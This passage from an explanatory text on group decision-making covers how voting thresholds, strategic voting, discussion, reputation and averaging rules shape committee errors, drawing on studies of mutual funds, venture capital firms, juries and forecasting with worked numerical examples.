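Csaszar and Eklund give an example of firms that look timid or reckless because of their rules, and also calculate how much risk an organisation appears willing to take. They start with each member's utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the member wants it. From these they derive the utility function of an imaginary single person who would make the same decisions as the organisation.

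The derivation has three steps. First, a member whose utility from a project is *u* votes yes with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). That is one half when *u* is zero and close to certainty when *u* is large, which allows for some inconsistency in people's judgments. Second, these probabilities combine according to the rule. Under unanimity they multiply, and under one-vote approval the organisation rejects a project only if everyone does. Third, Csaszar and Eklund convert the organisation's approval probability *s* back into a utility, log(*s*/(1 − *s*)). For two members with utilities *a* and *b*, the results are

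unanimity: −log(e⁻ᵃ + e⁻ᵇ + e⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾)

one-vote approval: log(eᵃ + eᵇ + eᵃ⁺ᵇ).

Because the largest term dominates each sum, the organisation's utility is close to the lowest of *a*, *b* and *a* + *b* under unanimity, and close to the highest under one-vote approval. The sum *a* + *b* matters when the members agree. If both dislike a project, a committee that requires unanimity is less likely to approve it than either member alone.

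In Csaszar and Eklund's example, member A gets a utility of 5 + *x* from a project that pays *x*, and member B gets −5 + 3*x*. The project is a bet that pays either 10 or −10. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the chance of winning at which the bet becomes worth taking.

| | Utility of losing | Utility of winning | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | −5 | 15 | 25% |
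| Member B | −35 | 25 | 58% |
| Organisation, unanimity | −40 | 15 | 73% |
| Organisation, one-vote approval | −5 | 40 | 11% |

Two organisations have the same two members, but one requires unanimity and the other requires only one yes vote. At even odds, the bet is equivalent to a certain loss of 2.5 for the first organisation and a certain gain of 4.4 for the second.

The figures of 73% and 11% depend on treating the organisation as one person who weighs winning against losing. If A and B each weigh the bet themselves and then vote, an organisation that requires unanimity becomes more likely than not to accept at about 58%, which is B's requirement. If one yes vote is enough, this happens at about 25%, which is A's requirement. The threshold still matters a great deal, but here it makes the organisation no more cautious than B and no bolder than A.

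The method also applies to members who want opposite things. Csaszar and Eklund imagine a university department in which one faction prefers theorists and the other empirical researchers. If both must agree, only candidates near the middle have much chance, and even the most acceptable one is approved only about 20% of the time. If either faction can hire alone, candidates at the extremes do best. A department that requires unanimity may therefore seem to value all-rounders, although nobody in it prefers them.

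### Evidence from mutual funds

Testing the model requires knowing how rejected projects would have turned out. Mutual funds, which pool investors' money to buy stocks and other assets, make this possible because the stocks they decline to buy still have published prices. Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, used these prices to study 153,457 purchases by 609 American funds between late 2004 and early 2007.

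He worked out each fund's decision structure from descriptions by the research firm Morningstar. Some funds had one manager. Others had several, who could each buy stocks alone (which he treated as one-vote approval) or had to agree (which he treated as unanimity).

Csaszar illustrates his measure of errors with a fund that chooses three stocks from six, whose returns turn out to be −5%, −2%, −1%, 1%, 3% and 4%. The benchmark is zero. The fund buys the stocks that return −2%, −1% and 4%. Its commission errors add up to 3 percentage points of losses, and its omission errors add up to 4 points of gains missed on the stocks that returned 1% and 3%. For the real funds, the benchmark was the average return of the stocks a fund might have bought, which Csaszar took to be those it had held at some point in the last seven quarters. He compared each fund's errors with those of 100,000 random portfolios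 of the same size. The error scores below show how far the funds' errors were from the random average, in standard deviations.

| Who could approve a purchase | Funds | Stocks bought per quarter | Omission error | Commission error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of several managers | 52 | 26.1 | −0.28 | 0.28 |
| A single manager | 324 | 15.3 | −0.17 | 0.15 |
| All managers together | 233 | 15.9 | −0.12 | 0.10 |

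Sah and Stiglitz's model predicts this pattern. After adjusting for the fund's risk, size, parent company and type of investment, Csaszar found that funds with one-vote approval had omission scores 0.15 to 0.17 lower than funds that required agreement, and commission scores 0.15 to 0.18 higher. He estimates that cutting an error score by 0.15 would raise an annual return of 10% to 11.3%. But the two differences cancelled out, so neither structure made fewer errors overall. Single managers scored in between on both errors, although their scores were not statistically distinguishable from those of funds that required agreement.

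Structure alone explained less than 1% of the variation in either type of error. This is unsurprising because stock returns are hard to predict, and Csaszar expects larger effects where outcomes depend less on luck.

How Csaszar coded the funds is a bigger weakness. When Morningstar named several managers without explaining how they worked together, he assumed that they had to agree, but some may have divided the portfolio or deferred to a senior colleague. Such mistakes would probably make the difference between structures look smaller than it was. Csaszar also had descriptions from only one date, December 2007, although he found that funds rarely changed their structure. He left out the fewer than 1% of funds that used an intermediate threshold, so the study can't show whether requiring three votes out of five works better than requiring two or four.

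"One-vote approval" also describes some of these funds only loosely. In one, three firms each chose ten stocks for their own part of the portfolio. Such a fund might buy more stocks because each firm has a quota to fill, and the firms may never have considered the same stocks. The study is good evidence that decision structure and errors are correlated, but weaker evidence that changing a committee's threshold would change its errors by the same amount.

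### When one enthusiast is enough

Venture capital firms, which invest in young companies, change their threshold with the stage of the investment. *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation* (Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 55 of the largest American firms, of which 35 answered. For the earliest "seed" investments, 60% of the firms let a single partner, or champion, go ahead whatever the others thought, and another 30% let a champion go ahead unless someone vetoed the investment. The share using a champion rule fell to 20% for the next stage of investment and was lower still for more mature companies. Most of the firms invest at every stage, so the same partners were switching to majority or unanimous voting as companies matured. Partners said they used the champion rule to catch exceptional companies, according to *Catching outliers*, a later version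 of the study.

Large payoffs alone do not justify this rule. Suppose one start-up in 50 returns 50 times the investment and the rest return nothing. The net gain from a good investment is 49 times the loss from a bad one, but bad investments are also 49 times as common. The two factors cancel, so five partners with the error rates used above should require three votes.

Malenko and colleagues therefore assume instead that each partner judges a different aspect of the start-up, such as its team, product or market. The start-up's value is the sum of these aspects and others that no partner can see. The best rule then depends on how often extreme strengths occur. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve, and a very large total usually comes from one very large part.

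Suppose a start-up has five independent strengths, and each exceeds any value *x* above 1 with probability 1/*x*, which is a heavy-tailed distribution. Its total could pass 100 because one strength exceeds 100, which has a probability of about 5%, or because all five exceed 20, which has a probability of one in 3.2 million. If the strengths follow a bell curve instead, five moderate strengths are more likely than one extreme strength. The chance that all five are at least one standard deviation above average is about one in 10,000, while the chance that any of them is at least five standard deviations above average is about one in 700,000.

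If strengths are heavy-tailed, most partners will see nothing special even in a future giant, and a majority will vote it down. Malenko and colleagues cite the investor Marc Andreessen, who said that Google, Facebook, eBay and Oracle all had both massive flaws and overpowering strengths as young companies. In their numerical example with five partners and 25 investments, the chance that at least one investment returns ten times the money or more is 55.7% with a champion rule, 20.2% with majority voting and 15% with unanimity.

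These percentages come from a model, and the survey did not test whether firms with champion rules earn more. Malenko and colleagues did confirm that returns are less skewed for later investments, which fits the switch to majority voting. But they could not observe the partners' information directly, and returns can be heavy-tailed even when the partners' impressions are not. Their argument also requires partners to have similar aims. If partners can use a champion rule to push through pet projects, the losses from bad investments may outweigh the gains from exceptional ones. Malenko and colleagues suggest this is one reason large companies seem to make little use of champion rules when choosing research projects.

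*How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?* (Fitzgerald and Ray, 2025) uses the internal scores of an American accelerator, a programme that gives start-ups a small investment and several weeks of training. Between 2017 and 2019, 24 judges scored applicants, and the firm accepted 120 start-ups. The judges often disagreed. If the firm had screened applicants by their lowest score, which is roughly what unanimity does, almost half of the start-ups it accepted might not have reached the first interview.

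The accelerator chose the start-ups with the highest average scores after the final interview. Fitzgerald and Ray call this a consensus rule and compared it with a champion rule, which would have chosen the start-ups with the highest single scores. The highest single score shows which applicants had at least one strong supporter, although neither rule is a vote threshold. Of the 111 start-ups that only one rule selected, the 48 selected by the consensus rule were 11 percentage points less likely to go out of business than the 63 that the champion rule would have selected. However, the champion rule's choices tended to reach higher valuations.

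The difference in survival is hard to interpret because the accelerator had given money and training to the 48 start-ups but not to the 63, and that help could have kept some of the 48 in business. The valuation result is more interesting because the champion rule's choices did better without this help, but it rests on only 79 start-ups with known valuations and is statistically weak. Hacamo (2025), in *Discussion of "Group Decision Making Under Real World Uncertainty"*, warns that very few companies could determine results about such rare outcomes. He recommends comparing scores across all applicants while controlling for funding.

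Fitzgerald and Ray also compared scores that judges gave alone, based on written applications, with scores they gave after interviewing the founders together and discussing them. Start-ups that only the group scores selected were 14 percentage points less likely to fail than those that only the solo scores would have selected. Here too, the accelerator helped only the start-ups that the group scores selected, and the judges knew more when they gave those scores. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of judging together from the effects of funding and better information.

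A champion rule can be risky because a start-up needs only one supporter, who may be biased. Judges working alone gave scores 8–11% higher to start-ups with a founder who shared their gender, ethnicity or university. Fitzgerald and Ray found no clear sign of this favouritism in the group scores, which they credit to the joint interviews and discussion. Hacamo suggests it may instead have faded because the applicants had changed, since the bias was concentrated among start-ups without revenue and the accelerator tended to select those with revenue.

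## How the rule changes the way members vote

Changing the threshold can change how members vote, although the calculations so far have mostly assumed that it doesn't. At the venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson, promising start-ups often failed to win enough votes from the partners, so the firm changed its rule to let a single yes vote approve an investment. The partners then became much less inclined to vote yes, and the new rule did not have the effect the firm wanted. Piezunka and Schilke's *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure* begins with this case and reports ten experiments on whether thresholds affect votes.

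A member who wants only the best result for the company can have a good reason to vote against her own evidence, so the partners need not have been timid or selfish. Voting against one's evidence for such a reason is one kind of strategic voting, which can also involve misreporting an estimate or a ranking.

### When a vote matters

A vote changes the outcome only when it is pivotal, and a member who assumes their vote is pivotal can infer something about how the others voted. Suppose half of all proposals are good, and each of five members has a private signal (evidence about the proposal) that is correct with probability 0.7. The errors in their signals are independent. Approving a bad proposal and rejecting a good one are equally harmful, so every member wants the company to approve a proposal if it is more likely than not to be good. Each favourable signal multiplies the odds that the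 proposal is good by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each unfavourable one multiplies them by 3/7.

Suppose one yes vote is enough for approval and the engineering head has a favourable signal. On her own evidence, the proposal has a 70% chance of being good. But if any colleague votes yes, the company will go ahead whatever she does, so her vote matters only if all four colleagues vote no. If they vote by their signals, four signals are then unfavourable and only hers is favourable. The odds that the proposal is good are (3/7)³, or about 0.08, a probability of about 7%. She should therefore vote no.

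Under the unanimity rule, the same reasoning applies to a member who doubts the proposal. His no vote matters only if the other four all vote yes. In that case, the odds that the proposal is good are (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a 93% chance, so he should vote yes. Neither member has to predict how colleagues will vote. Both can vote as if their votes were decisive, because otherwise their votes don't change the outcome.

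| Yes votes required | Colleagues' votes when one vote is pivotal | Chance the proposal is good, if own signal is favourable | Chance the proposal is good, if own signal is unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 yes, 4 no | 7% | 1% |
| 2 | 1 yes, 3 no | 30% | 7% |
| 3 | 2 yes, 2 no | 70% | 30% |
| 4 | 3 yes, 1 no | 93% | 70% |
| 5 | 4 yes, 0 no | 99% | 93% |

Three is the only threshold at which a favourable signal puts the chance above 50% and an unfavourable one puts it below. It is also the best threshold for these members if they vote by their signals. These thresholds coincide because the best threshold, *k*, is the one at which the company should approve a proposal with exactly *k* favourable signals and reject one with *k* − 1, and a pivotal member is always in one of those two cases.

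Majority voting can give members reason to vote against their own impressions. The optimistic executives described earlier approve 90% of good launches and 60% of bad ones. Under majority rule, one executive's vote decides the outcome only when the other four split evenly. If the others' votes follow their impressions and the deciding member has a favourable impression, the chance that the launch is good is only 17%. An optimist who knows how optimistic the committee is should therefore vote no. With a threshold of four, the best one for these executives, a vote is decisive only when three of the other four vote yes. A deciding member with a favourable impression can then vote yes, because the chance that the launch is good is 56%.

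In *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996), Austen-Smith and Banks used pivotal reasoning to question the foundations of Condorcet's theorem. Most proofs had assumed that members vote sincerely, meaning that each votes as he or she would if deciding alone. Austen-Smith and Banks showed that even when everyone wants the better option to win, sincere voting by everyone is generally not a Nash equilibrium, meaning that at least one member could do better by changing only their own behaviour. They concluded that nobody had yet satisfactorily explained why rational members of a majority would always do better than individuals.

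### When everyone reasons this way

If all five members vote strategically, they can no longer assume that the others are voting according to their own signals. Suppose every doubter on a committee that requires unanimity votes yes. The other four members then vote yes on every proposal, so their votes contain no information. A doubter should go back to trusting his own signal and vote no.

The stable pattern lies in between. Let *s* be the probability that a member with an unfavourable signal votes yes anyway, while members with favourable signals always vote yes. Each colleague then votes yes with probability 0.7 + 0.3*s* if the proposal is good and 0.3 + 0.7*s* if it is bad. A doubter is willing to vote either way when a pivotal vote leaves the odds even:

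(3/7) × ((0.7 + 0.3*s*) / (0.3 + 0.7*s*))⁴ = 1.

This gives *s* ≈ 0.58, so doubters vote yes 58% of the time. With a threshold of four, they vote yes 18% of the time. Members with favourable signals vote no 58% of the time when the threshold is one and 18% of the time when it is two. The table compares these results with those for members who vote by their signals.

| Yes votes required | Good proposals approved, voting by signals | Good proposals approved, strategic voting | Bad proposals approved, voting by signals | Bad proposals approved, strategic voting |
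|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 82% | 83% | 49% |
| 2 | 97% | 89% | 47% | 36% |
| 3 | 84% | 84% | 16% | 16% |
| 4 | 53% | 64% | 3% | 11% |
| 5 | 17% | 51% | 0.2% | 18% |

Strategic voting partly offsets the harm done by an extreme threshold. Under unanimity, the committee approves 51% of good proposals when members vote strategically, instead of 17%. It also approves 18% of bad ones, slightly more than under majority voting. Overall it is wrong 33% of the time, compared with 30% for any one member deciding alone.

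Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, derived this kind of result for criminal juries. In their model, unanimity can produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, although people often defend it as a way to protect innocent defendants, even if more guilty ones go free. The chance of convicting an innocent defendant may rise as the jury grows, because a juror on a larger jury has more reason to think that a lone doubt is mistaken. With the signals used here, a jury of three would convict 14% of innocent defendants, a jury of five 18% and a jury of twelve 21%, and the figure approaches 23% for very large juries. If the rule requires a fixed share of votes short of unanimity, both error rates approach zero as the jury grows.

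These results depend on jurors making a demanding calculation correctly and expecting the others to do the same. They also depend on two features of the model that real trials lack: jurors vote without talking, and a single vote for acquittal frees the defendant.

### Mistrials and talking before the vote

Coughlan changed both features in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997), one at a time. He first allowed for mistrials, so that a divided jury leads to a new trial instead of an acquittal. A vote to acquit is then pivotal in two cases. It causes a mistrial if the others all vote to convict, and it completes the acquittal if they all vote to acquit. With five jurors and the signals used above, a juror whose evidence points to innocence has a 17% chance that the other four all vote to acquit and an 8% chance that they all vote to convict. An honest vote is the better choice in the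 more likely case, and in the other case it leads only to a retrial. Company committees often lack this safeguard, because they usually drop a proposal that doesn't win approval. A committee that sends divided cases to a fresh panel would come closer to Coughlan's model.

Coughlan also let jurors hold a non-binding straw poll before the real vote. If members of the product committee want the same thing, they have no reason to lie in the poll, because an accurate count leads everyone to the decision they all prefer. If the poll shows four favourable signals and one unfavourable one, the member with the unfavourable signal learns that the proposal has a 93% chance of being good and votes yes. If it shows only two favourable signals, everyone votes no. The committee is right 84% of the time whether the formal rule requires one, three or five yes votes. For both changes, he found fairly general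 conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium and unanimity makes fewer errors than any other rule.

The case for talking first is weaker when members have different aims. Suppose the finance head needs a 75% chance of success to support a launch, while his four colleagues need only 50% and will control the final majority vote. His report in the straw poll matters only if the others' signals split two against two. If his signal is favourable in that case, the chance of success is 70%. An honest report would lead his colleagues to approve a launch he would rather stop, so he reports an unfavourable signal. As Li and Suen summarise Coughlan's result, members known to have different preferences cannot fully share their information under any voting rule.

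Members may also be unsure about each other's preferences. Li and Suen cite later examples by Austen-Smith and Feddersen in which discussion can then reveal all the information under majority voting but not under unanimity. In *Judging the Jury Vote*, Chen (2002) quotes Feddersen as saying that unanimity does not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested whether people vote strategically. Groups of three or six had to guess which of two jars the experimenters had chosen, where one jar stood for guilt and the other for innocence. Each participant privately saw the colour of one ball, which matched the jar 70% of the time. When conviction required unanimity and participants could not communicate, those with an "innocent" ball voted to convict 36% of the time in groups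 of three and 48% of the time in groups of six. The equilibrium calculation above gives 31% and 65%. Participants voted against their evidence much less often under majority voting.

The participants therefore voted roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model predicts, but contrary to the model, their groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority voting. A small departure from the predicted behaviour has a large effect because all six members must vote to convict. If people with an "innocent" ball vote to convict 65% of the time, a group of six under the unanimity rule convicts an innocent defendant with probability 0.19. At 48%, the probability is about 0.07. The experiment is good evidence that unanimity makes doubters more willing to vote yes, but it suggests that the effect may be too weak to make wrongful convictions more likely than under majority voting.

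### Ten experiments on investment votes

Piezunka and Schilke studied the question in investment committees rather than juries. Their participants played partners in a venture capital firm and read short profiles of nine start-ups, based on real companies from the accelerator Y Combinator. Four had grown steadily and five had failed, but participants did not know this. In the first study, teams of MBA students expected to be graded on their team's results. A team earned two points for investing in a success and lost one for investing in a failure, and its score did not change if it declined to invest. Participants voted alone, and the instructions differed only in how many votes the team needed to invest.

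Participants approved an average of 2.86 start-ups when one yes vote was enough and 3.89, or 36% more, when the team needed two. Seven of the ten studies reported averages of this kind.

| What the study compared | Participants | Average approvals out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| One yes vote needed, or two | 140 | 2.86, 3.89 |
| One, two or three yes votes needed | 351 | 3.74, 4.22, 4.65 |
| One or two yes votes needed, with abstention allowed | 328 | 3.67, 4.16 |
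| Three no votes needed to block, or one | 232 | 4.66, 5.26 |
| One or three yes votes needed, with questions about what a pivotal vote implies | 410 | 3.49, 4.48 |
| One or two yes votes needed, with a question about the chance of being pivotal | 355 | 4.04, 4.58 |
| One yes vote needed, after an essay on an unrelated topic or on being the only supporter | 401 | 3.84, 3.45 |

Participants in the first study were full-time students, but most participants in the next six were working professionals at an online seminar on entrepreneurship. An eighth study, with 510 participants, compared groups of three with groups of six. Participants again approved more start-ups when the threshold was three votes instead of one, and Piezunka and Schilke found no clear sign that group size altered the effect.

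In a study of 623 people, the threshold had a clear effect in groups that voted without talking first, but in groups that talked the effect was smaller and not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.099). This fits Coughlan's argument, since members who have heard their colleagues' views have less to infer from a hypothetical tie.

The last study, of 99 executive MBA students, varied how much participants knew. In some profiles, several lines were blurred, and the instructions explained that teammates could read them. In others, the participant could read several lines that teammates could not. The threshold strongly affected votes on the blurred profiles but had no detectable effect when the participant knew more than the teammates. A poorly informed member has good reason to leave the decision to others, and a high threshold makes voting yes a safe way to do so.

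Some evidence suggests that pivotal reasoning causes the effect, but it is not conclusive. In one study, participants' agreement with two statements, including that being the only member to vote yes could harm their team's results, statistically accounted for part of the threshold's effect. But they rated the statements before voting, which may have prompted the reasoning the ratings were meant to measure. In the essay study, participants who first imagined being the only supporter approved 10% fewer start-ups. But the essay also asked whether voting yes would look like a good choice in retrospect, which could have made them worry about regret. Participants' estimates of how likely they were to be pivotal did not explain the effect, but the theory doesn't require them to, because it concerns what a pivotal vote implies, however rare such a vote is.

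In the first study, participants voted for 32% of start-ups under the one-vote rule and 43% under the two-vote rule. If a team's five members voted independently at the lower rate, the team would approve 85% of start-ups when one vote was enough and 51% when two were required. If they voted at the higher rate under the two-vote rule, the team would approve 72%. By this rough calculation, the change in votes would undo about three-fifths of the effect of the change in the rule.

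Piezunka and Schilke pooled two studies, with a total of 50 teams, to compare team decisions directly. The number of investments did not differ significantly between the two rules (p = 0.09). Fifty teams are too few to show that the two effects cancel out, and the result is compatible with a moderate difference. They also counted everybody's ballots under each rule. Under the two-vote rule, teams that had expected that rule made significantly more investments than teams that had expected the one-vote rule. The difference was not significant when the same ballots were counted under the one-vote rule.

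Piezunka and Schilke suggest that a firm changing its threshold should first let well-informed members share what they know. They also suggest that a firm could keep the threshold secret so that members cannot adjust to it. Secrecy seems hard to sustain in a committee that meets every month, because members can work out the rule from a few results. It would also stop them from checking that the chair had counted the votes properly.

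### Who does the research

So far, members have received their signals without any work, but real members have to read reports, call customers or run tests. Their chance of being pivotal then affects how much of this work they do. Suppose a right decision is worth €100,000 more to the company than a wrong one, and each of five members personally gets a fifth of any benefit. A member who does the research is right 70% of the time, while one who guesses is right 50% of the time.

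If one member decides alone, research raises the company's expected profit by €20,000 and the member's own share by €4,000. In a committee of five that votes by majority, the fifth member's vote matters only when the other four split evenly, which happens 26% of the time if they have done their research. The fifth member's research therefore raises the committee's accuracy by only 5.3 percentage points, worth €5,300 to the company and about €1,060 to the member. If the research takes time and effort worth €2,000 to the member, it is worth doing for the company but not for the member. In a committee of 21, one person's research adds only 0.6 percentage points to accuracy.

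Research on a project creates a free-rider problem, since every member benefits from research that someone else does. Li and Suen describe a remedy for a committee whose members all lean towards a project. The committee can commit in advance to a stricter standard of evidence than it would otherwise choose, so members who want the project approved have to find better evidence for it. The committee will sometimes reject a project that its evidence supports, but the better research can outweigh these mistakes. Li and Suen offer this as one reason committees can seem too cautious about proposals they like. The commitment is hard to keep, because once the evidence is in, every member may prefer to relax the standard.

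A committee can vote on whether to buy information for all its members, such as a market test. *The Role of Information in Collective Decisions* (Figueroa, Guerra and Silva, 2026) shows why members may value such a test differently when deciding as a group than when deciding alone. In the paper's example, a change will pay Jane either 6 or −1, with equal probability, and the status quo pays 0. Deciding alone without information, she would choose the change, with an expected payoff of 2.5. A test that reveals the outcome in advance would let her avoid the loss and raise her expected payoff to 3, so it is worth 0.5 to her.

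Suppose Jane needs a majority in a group with Anne and Bob. If both expect to lose from the change on average, they will block it without a test, and Jane will get nothing. If the test would give her an ally for her preferred choice whatever the result, she can expect 3, so the test is worth 3 to her. But if Anne and Bob would outvote her and choose the change even when the test shows she will lose from it, the test is worth nothing to her. Members therefore want more information than they would if deciding alone when they expect to disagree without it, and less when they expect to disagree once they have it.

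Figueroa and colleagues tested this with Colombian students, each grouped with two computer players whose payoffs the researchers varied. The students' votes for information followed the predicted pattern when the information could have changed their own preferred choice, but the results were inconclusive when it could not. The prediction implies that a company executive who already has the votes for a launch may oppose a cheap, useful market test simply because it could lose her the majority.

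### Reputation and secrecy

Members may also care about how their votes make them look. *Delegation to a Group* (Fehrler and Janas, 2021) models experts whose only interest in the decision is appearing competent to their manager. An expert can pay for information about which of two options is right. Competent experts always learn the answer, but less competent ones sometimes learn nothing. The manager can question the experts one by one and then decide, or let them discuss the options in private and decide by majority vote.

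An expert who has learned nothing cannot admit this to the manager without looking incompetent, so he may bluff. Suppose one of two experts knows the answer and the other guesses. Their answers conflict half the time, and a manager who cannot tell which expert knows must then choose at random, so the manager is right 75% of the time overall. In a private meeting, the uninformed expert can admit his ignorance without harming his reputation outside the room and follow the informed one, so the pair is always right.

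Privacy also weakens the incentive to become informed. If the manager sees only the group's decision, they can infer little about any one expert from a good result, and an expert's own research may be redundant if another member has already done some. Fehrler and Janas's model therefore predicts that a group will use information better but may collect less of it. In their laboratory experiment, uninformed experts were more honest with each other than with the manager. Groups bought less information when it was expensive, but the drop was much smaller than predicted, and delegation led to more correct decisions at every cost level. More than 60% of the managers nonetheless chose to question experts individually, and a majority still did so in a version where the group only advised and the manager made the final decision.

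The same trade-off applies to the choice between public and secret votes. If a company publishes how each member voted and later learns whether the product sold, members have a reason to prepare, because a record of good votes will earn them credit. But a public ballot also discourages members from abstaining, even though that may be the most useful thing an uninformed member can do, and it lets a superior punish an unwelcome vote. A secret ballot removes these pressures along with the credit for good work. Fehrler and Janas's result depends on private discussion, which a secret ballot does not guarantee. Members may still bluff in an open meeting with their manager in the room, even if they vote secretly afterwards.

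Public records also work less well for rejected projects. If the company never learns how a rejected product would have sold, nobody can tell that a member was wrong to vote against it, whereas a member who wrongly votes yes may have to explain a visible failure. A member who cares about her reputation may therefore vote no on proposals that she thinks are slightly more likely to succeed than fail.

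### Shared blame

A higher threshold can make a yes vote feel safer, whatever the evidence, because members share responsibility for a failure. If one vote is enough, a member who backs a failure may have been its only supporter, but if three are needed, at least two colleagues must have backed it too, and each may feel less responsible. Piezunka and Schilke mention this diffusion of responsibility as a possible explanation their experiments did not test. It predicts the same rise in yes votes as pivotal reasoning, and the essay about being the only supporter could have worked by making participants feel exposed.

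The study with blurred profiles is some evidence against shared blame being the main cause. Well-informed members would also share responsibility under a higher threshold, yet the threshold did not detectably affect well-informed participants. But they may have felt confident enough not to worry about blame.

Unanimity complicates the sharing of blame, because every member could have stopped the project alone. If five members vote yes when only three votes are needed, each can truthfully say that the company would have gone ahead anyway, which no member can say under unanimity. A member who feels less guilty when more people supported the project will find unanimity comforting, while one who asks whether he could have prevented the failure will find it a burden. Replacing the other human members with computer players, as Figueroa and colleagues did, could help separate the explanations, because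 computer players' votes can still contain information but there is no other person to share the blame.

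## Averages, medians and other compromises

Committees often have to agree on a number, such as a forecast, a price or a budget. Suppose the product committee is forecasting next year's sales of a fan the company already makes. The five forecasts, in thousands of units, are 100, 110, 120, 130 and 190, and the company later sells 120. The committee could combine the forecasts in several ways.

| Rule | How it works | Result | Scale it needs |
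|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the forecasts and divide by the number of members | 130 | Numbers with meaningful differences |
| Median | Put the forecasts in order and take the middle one | 120 | Any ordered scale, including grades |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the same number of forecasts from each end (here one) and average the rest | 120 | Numbers with meaningful differences |
| Quantile rule, with *p* = 0.25 | Take the forecast at position *pn* in the ordered list, rounding up (here the second lowest) | 110 | Any ordered scale, including grades |

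In a quantile rule, *p* ranges from 0, which gives the lowest forecast, to 1, which gives the highest. With an odd number of members, *p* = 0.5 gives the median. An even-numbered committee has two middle forecasts and must pick one or, if the scale allows it, take the point halfway between them.

Deciding by a quantile of the members' forecasts is equivalent to voting with a set threshold. If each of the five members votes to launch the air purifier only when their own forecast reaches the break-even point of 42,000, a majority vote always leads to the same decision as launching only when the median forecast reaches 42,000. Requiring four yes votes is equivalent to launching only when the second-lowest forecast reaches 42,000.

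### What averaging does to errors

The accuracy of the mean depends on how wrong the members are and how much they disagree. If *m* is the mean of the forecasts *xᵢ* and *t* is the true value, then

(*m* − *t*)² = average of (*xᵢ* − *t*)² − average of (*xᵢ* − *m*)².

The mean's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the spread of their forecasts, measured as the average squared distance from the mean. In the example, the members' squared errors are 400, 100, 0, 100 and 4,900, which average 1,100. The squared distances from the mean are 900, 400, 100, 0 and 3,600, which average 1,000. The difference is 100, the square of the mean's error of 10.

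The proof starts by writing each member's error as (*xᵢ* − *m*) + (*m* − *t*). Squaring this produces a cross term, 2(*xᵢ* − *m*)(*m* − *t*), which averages to zero because the distances above and below the mean cancel. The mean's squared error therefore never exceeds the members' average squared error for any set of numbers, whether or not the members are competent or independent.

That guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because one wild forecast can account for most of the members' average squared error. The forecast of 190 contributes 980 of the 1,100, and the mean is no closer to the truth than three of the five members. More disagreement doesn't necessarily make the mean more accurate. If the highest forecast were 290, the spread would rise from 1,000 to 5,000, but the members' average squared error would rise from 1,100 to 5,900, and the mean's from 100 to 900. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020)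 discusses another explanation for accurate averages, that errors fall evenly on both sides of the truth and cancel. That would explain much more, but it is an assumption about the members, and it fails if they all rely on the same optimistic survey.

*On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) points out that the median always beats about half of the individual estimates. If the truth lies above the median, the median is closer to it than every forecast below the median, and if the truth lies below, the median is closer than every forecast above. The median can still do worse than the average member. Suppose three members forecast 100, two better-informed members forecast 150, and the truth is 150. The median is off by 50, while the mean, at 120, is off by 30.

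### Galton's ox

The best-known example of combining estimates comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, England, where people paid sixpence to guess the dressed weight of an ox (its weight after butchering). Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, reported that the median of 787 guesses was 1,207 pounds and that the ox weighed 1,198. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, found from Galton's working papers that the median was actually 1,208 pounds and the true weight 1,197, an error of 11 pounds, or 0.9%.

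The mean guess of the ox's weight was 1,197 pounds, correct to the nearest pound. The standard deviation was about 62 pounds, so almost all of the guessers' average squared error came from the spread of their guesses, which averaging removed. The low guesses extended further from the centre than the high ones, which pulled the mean below the median and, by chance, to the true weight. In the fan example, one extreme forecast pulls the mean away from the truth, so trimming the extremes helps. Trimming would have made the estimate of the ox's weight worse, as Wallis notes.

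One contest is weak evidence of how often a group will do this well. It is also unclear how expert this group was. A reader wrote to *Nature* that most competitors in such contests were butchers, farmers or others who worked with cattle. Galton (1907) replied that he had inferred that many were not experts, but had no facts to test this.

Galton wanted juries to use the median when setting damages, and councils to use it when deciding how much money to grant. Karl Pearson, his biographer, quotes his objection to the average in *Statistical Investigations*: it gives "voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness". Pearson also describes a shortcut for finding the median from shows of hands. The chair names two sums and asks who wants less than the lower one, who wants more than the higher one and who wants something in between. Suppose 16% of a large council want less than €100,000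 and 31% want more than €200,000. If the members' views follow a bell curve, the lower sum is about one standard deviation below the median and the higher sum half a standard deviation above it, so the median is about €167,000.

### Exaggeration

Averaging also rewards members who deliberately exaggerate. The member who forecasts 190 thinks the mean of 130 is too low. If he reports 490 instead, the mean becomes 190, his own forecast. Exaggerating would not help him if the committee used the median, because his forecast is already above the median of 120. He could change the median only by reporting less than 120, which would move it further from his own view. Dietrich and List prove that no member can use a false report to pull the median, or any other quantile, towards his or her own estimate.

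If the committee uses the mean, the other members can exaggerate in return. Suppose all five want the mean to be as close as possible to their own forecasts and may report anything from 0 to 1,000. The stable outcome is that the four lower forecasters report 0 and the highest reports 950, which gives a mean of 190. Lowering the maximum report to 500 changes the stable mean to 130, and lowering it to 200 changes the mean to 120. The committee's forecast would therefore depend on the largest number the form accepts.

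A trimmed mean limits how far a member can shift the result by exaggerating. The highest forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating, because the committee drops his forecast anyway. But the member who forecasts 130 can raise the trimmed mean from 120 to 140 by reporting 190 or more.

Under the median, members have no reason to misreport if they want the result to match their honest estimate. But a sales head who expects 100 and wants a high forecast, perhaps to win a bigger budget, can report 130 and raise the median from 120 to 130. He can't raise it any further alone, whereas he could raise the mean as high as he liked. Three members acting together can set the median wherever they want.

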